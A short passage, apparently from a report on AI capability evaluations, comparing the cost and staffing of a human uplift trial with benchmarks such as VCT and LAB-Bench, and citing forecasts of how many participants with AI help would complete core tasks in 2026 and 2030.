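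Repeating the trial would settle more than arguing about its design. Righetti proposes running a trial about every six months and using the results to check benchmarks, which developers could keep running on each new model. The first trial cost $1.9 million, while Righetti puts the cost of VCT at $0.4 million and LAB-Bench at $2.9 million. These figures weaken SecureBio's argument that benchmarks are much cheaper, at least to develop. Staff were scarcer than money, since the trial took four people more than a year.

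After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters predicted that 7% of an AI group would complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. Active Site scheduled a follow-up trial for later in 2026, but no results appear to have been published by 5 December.
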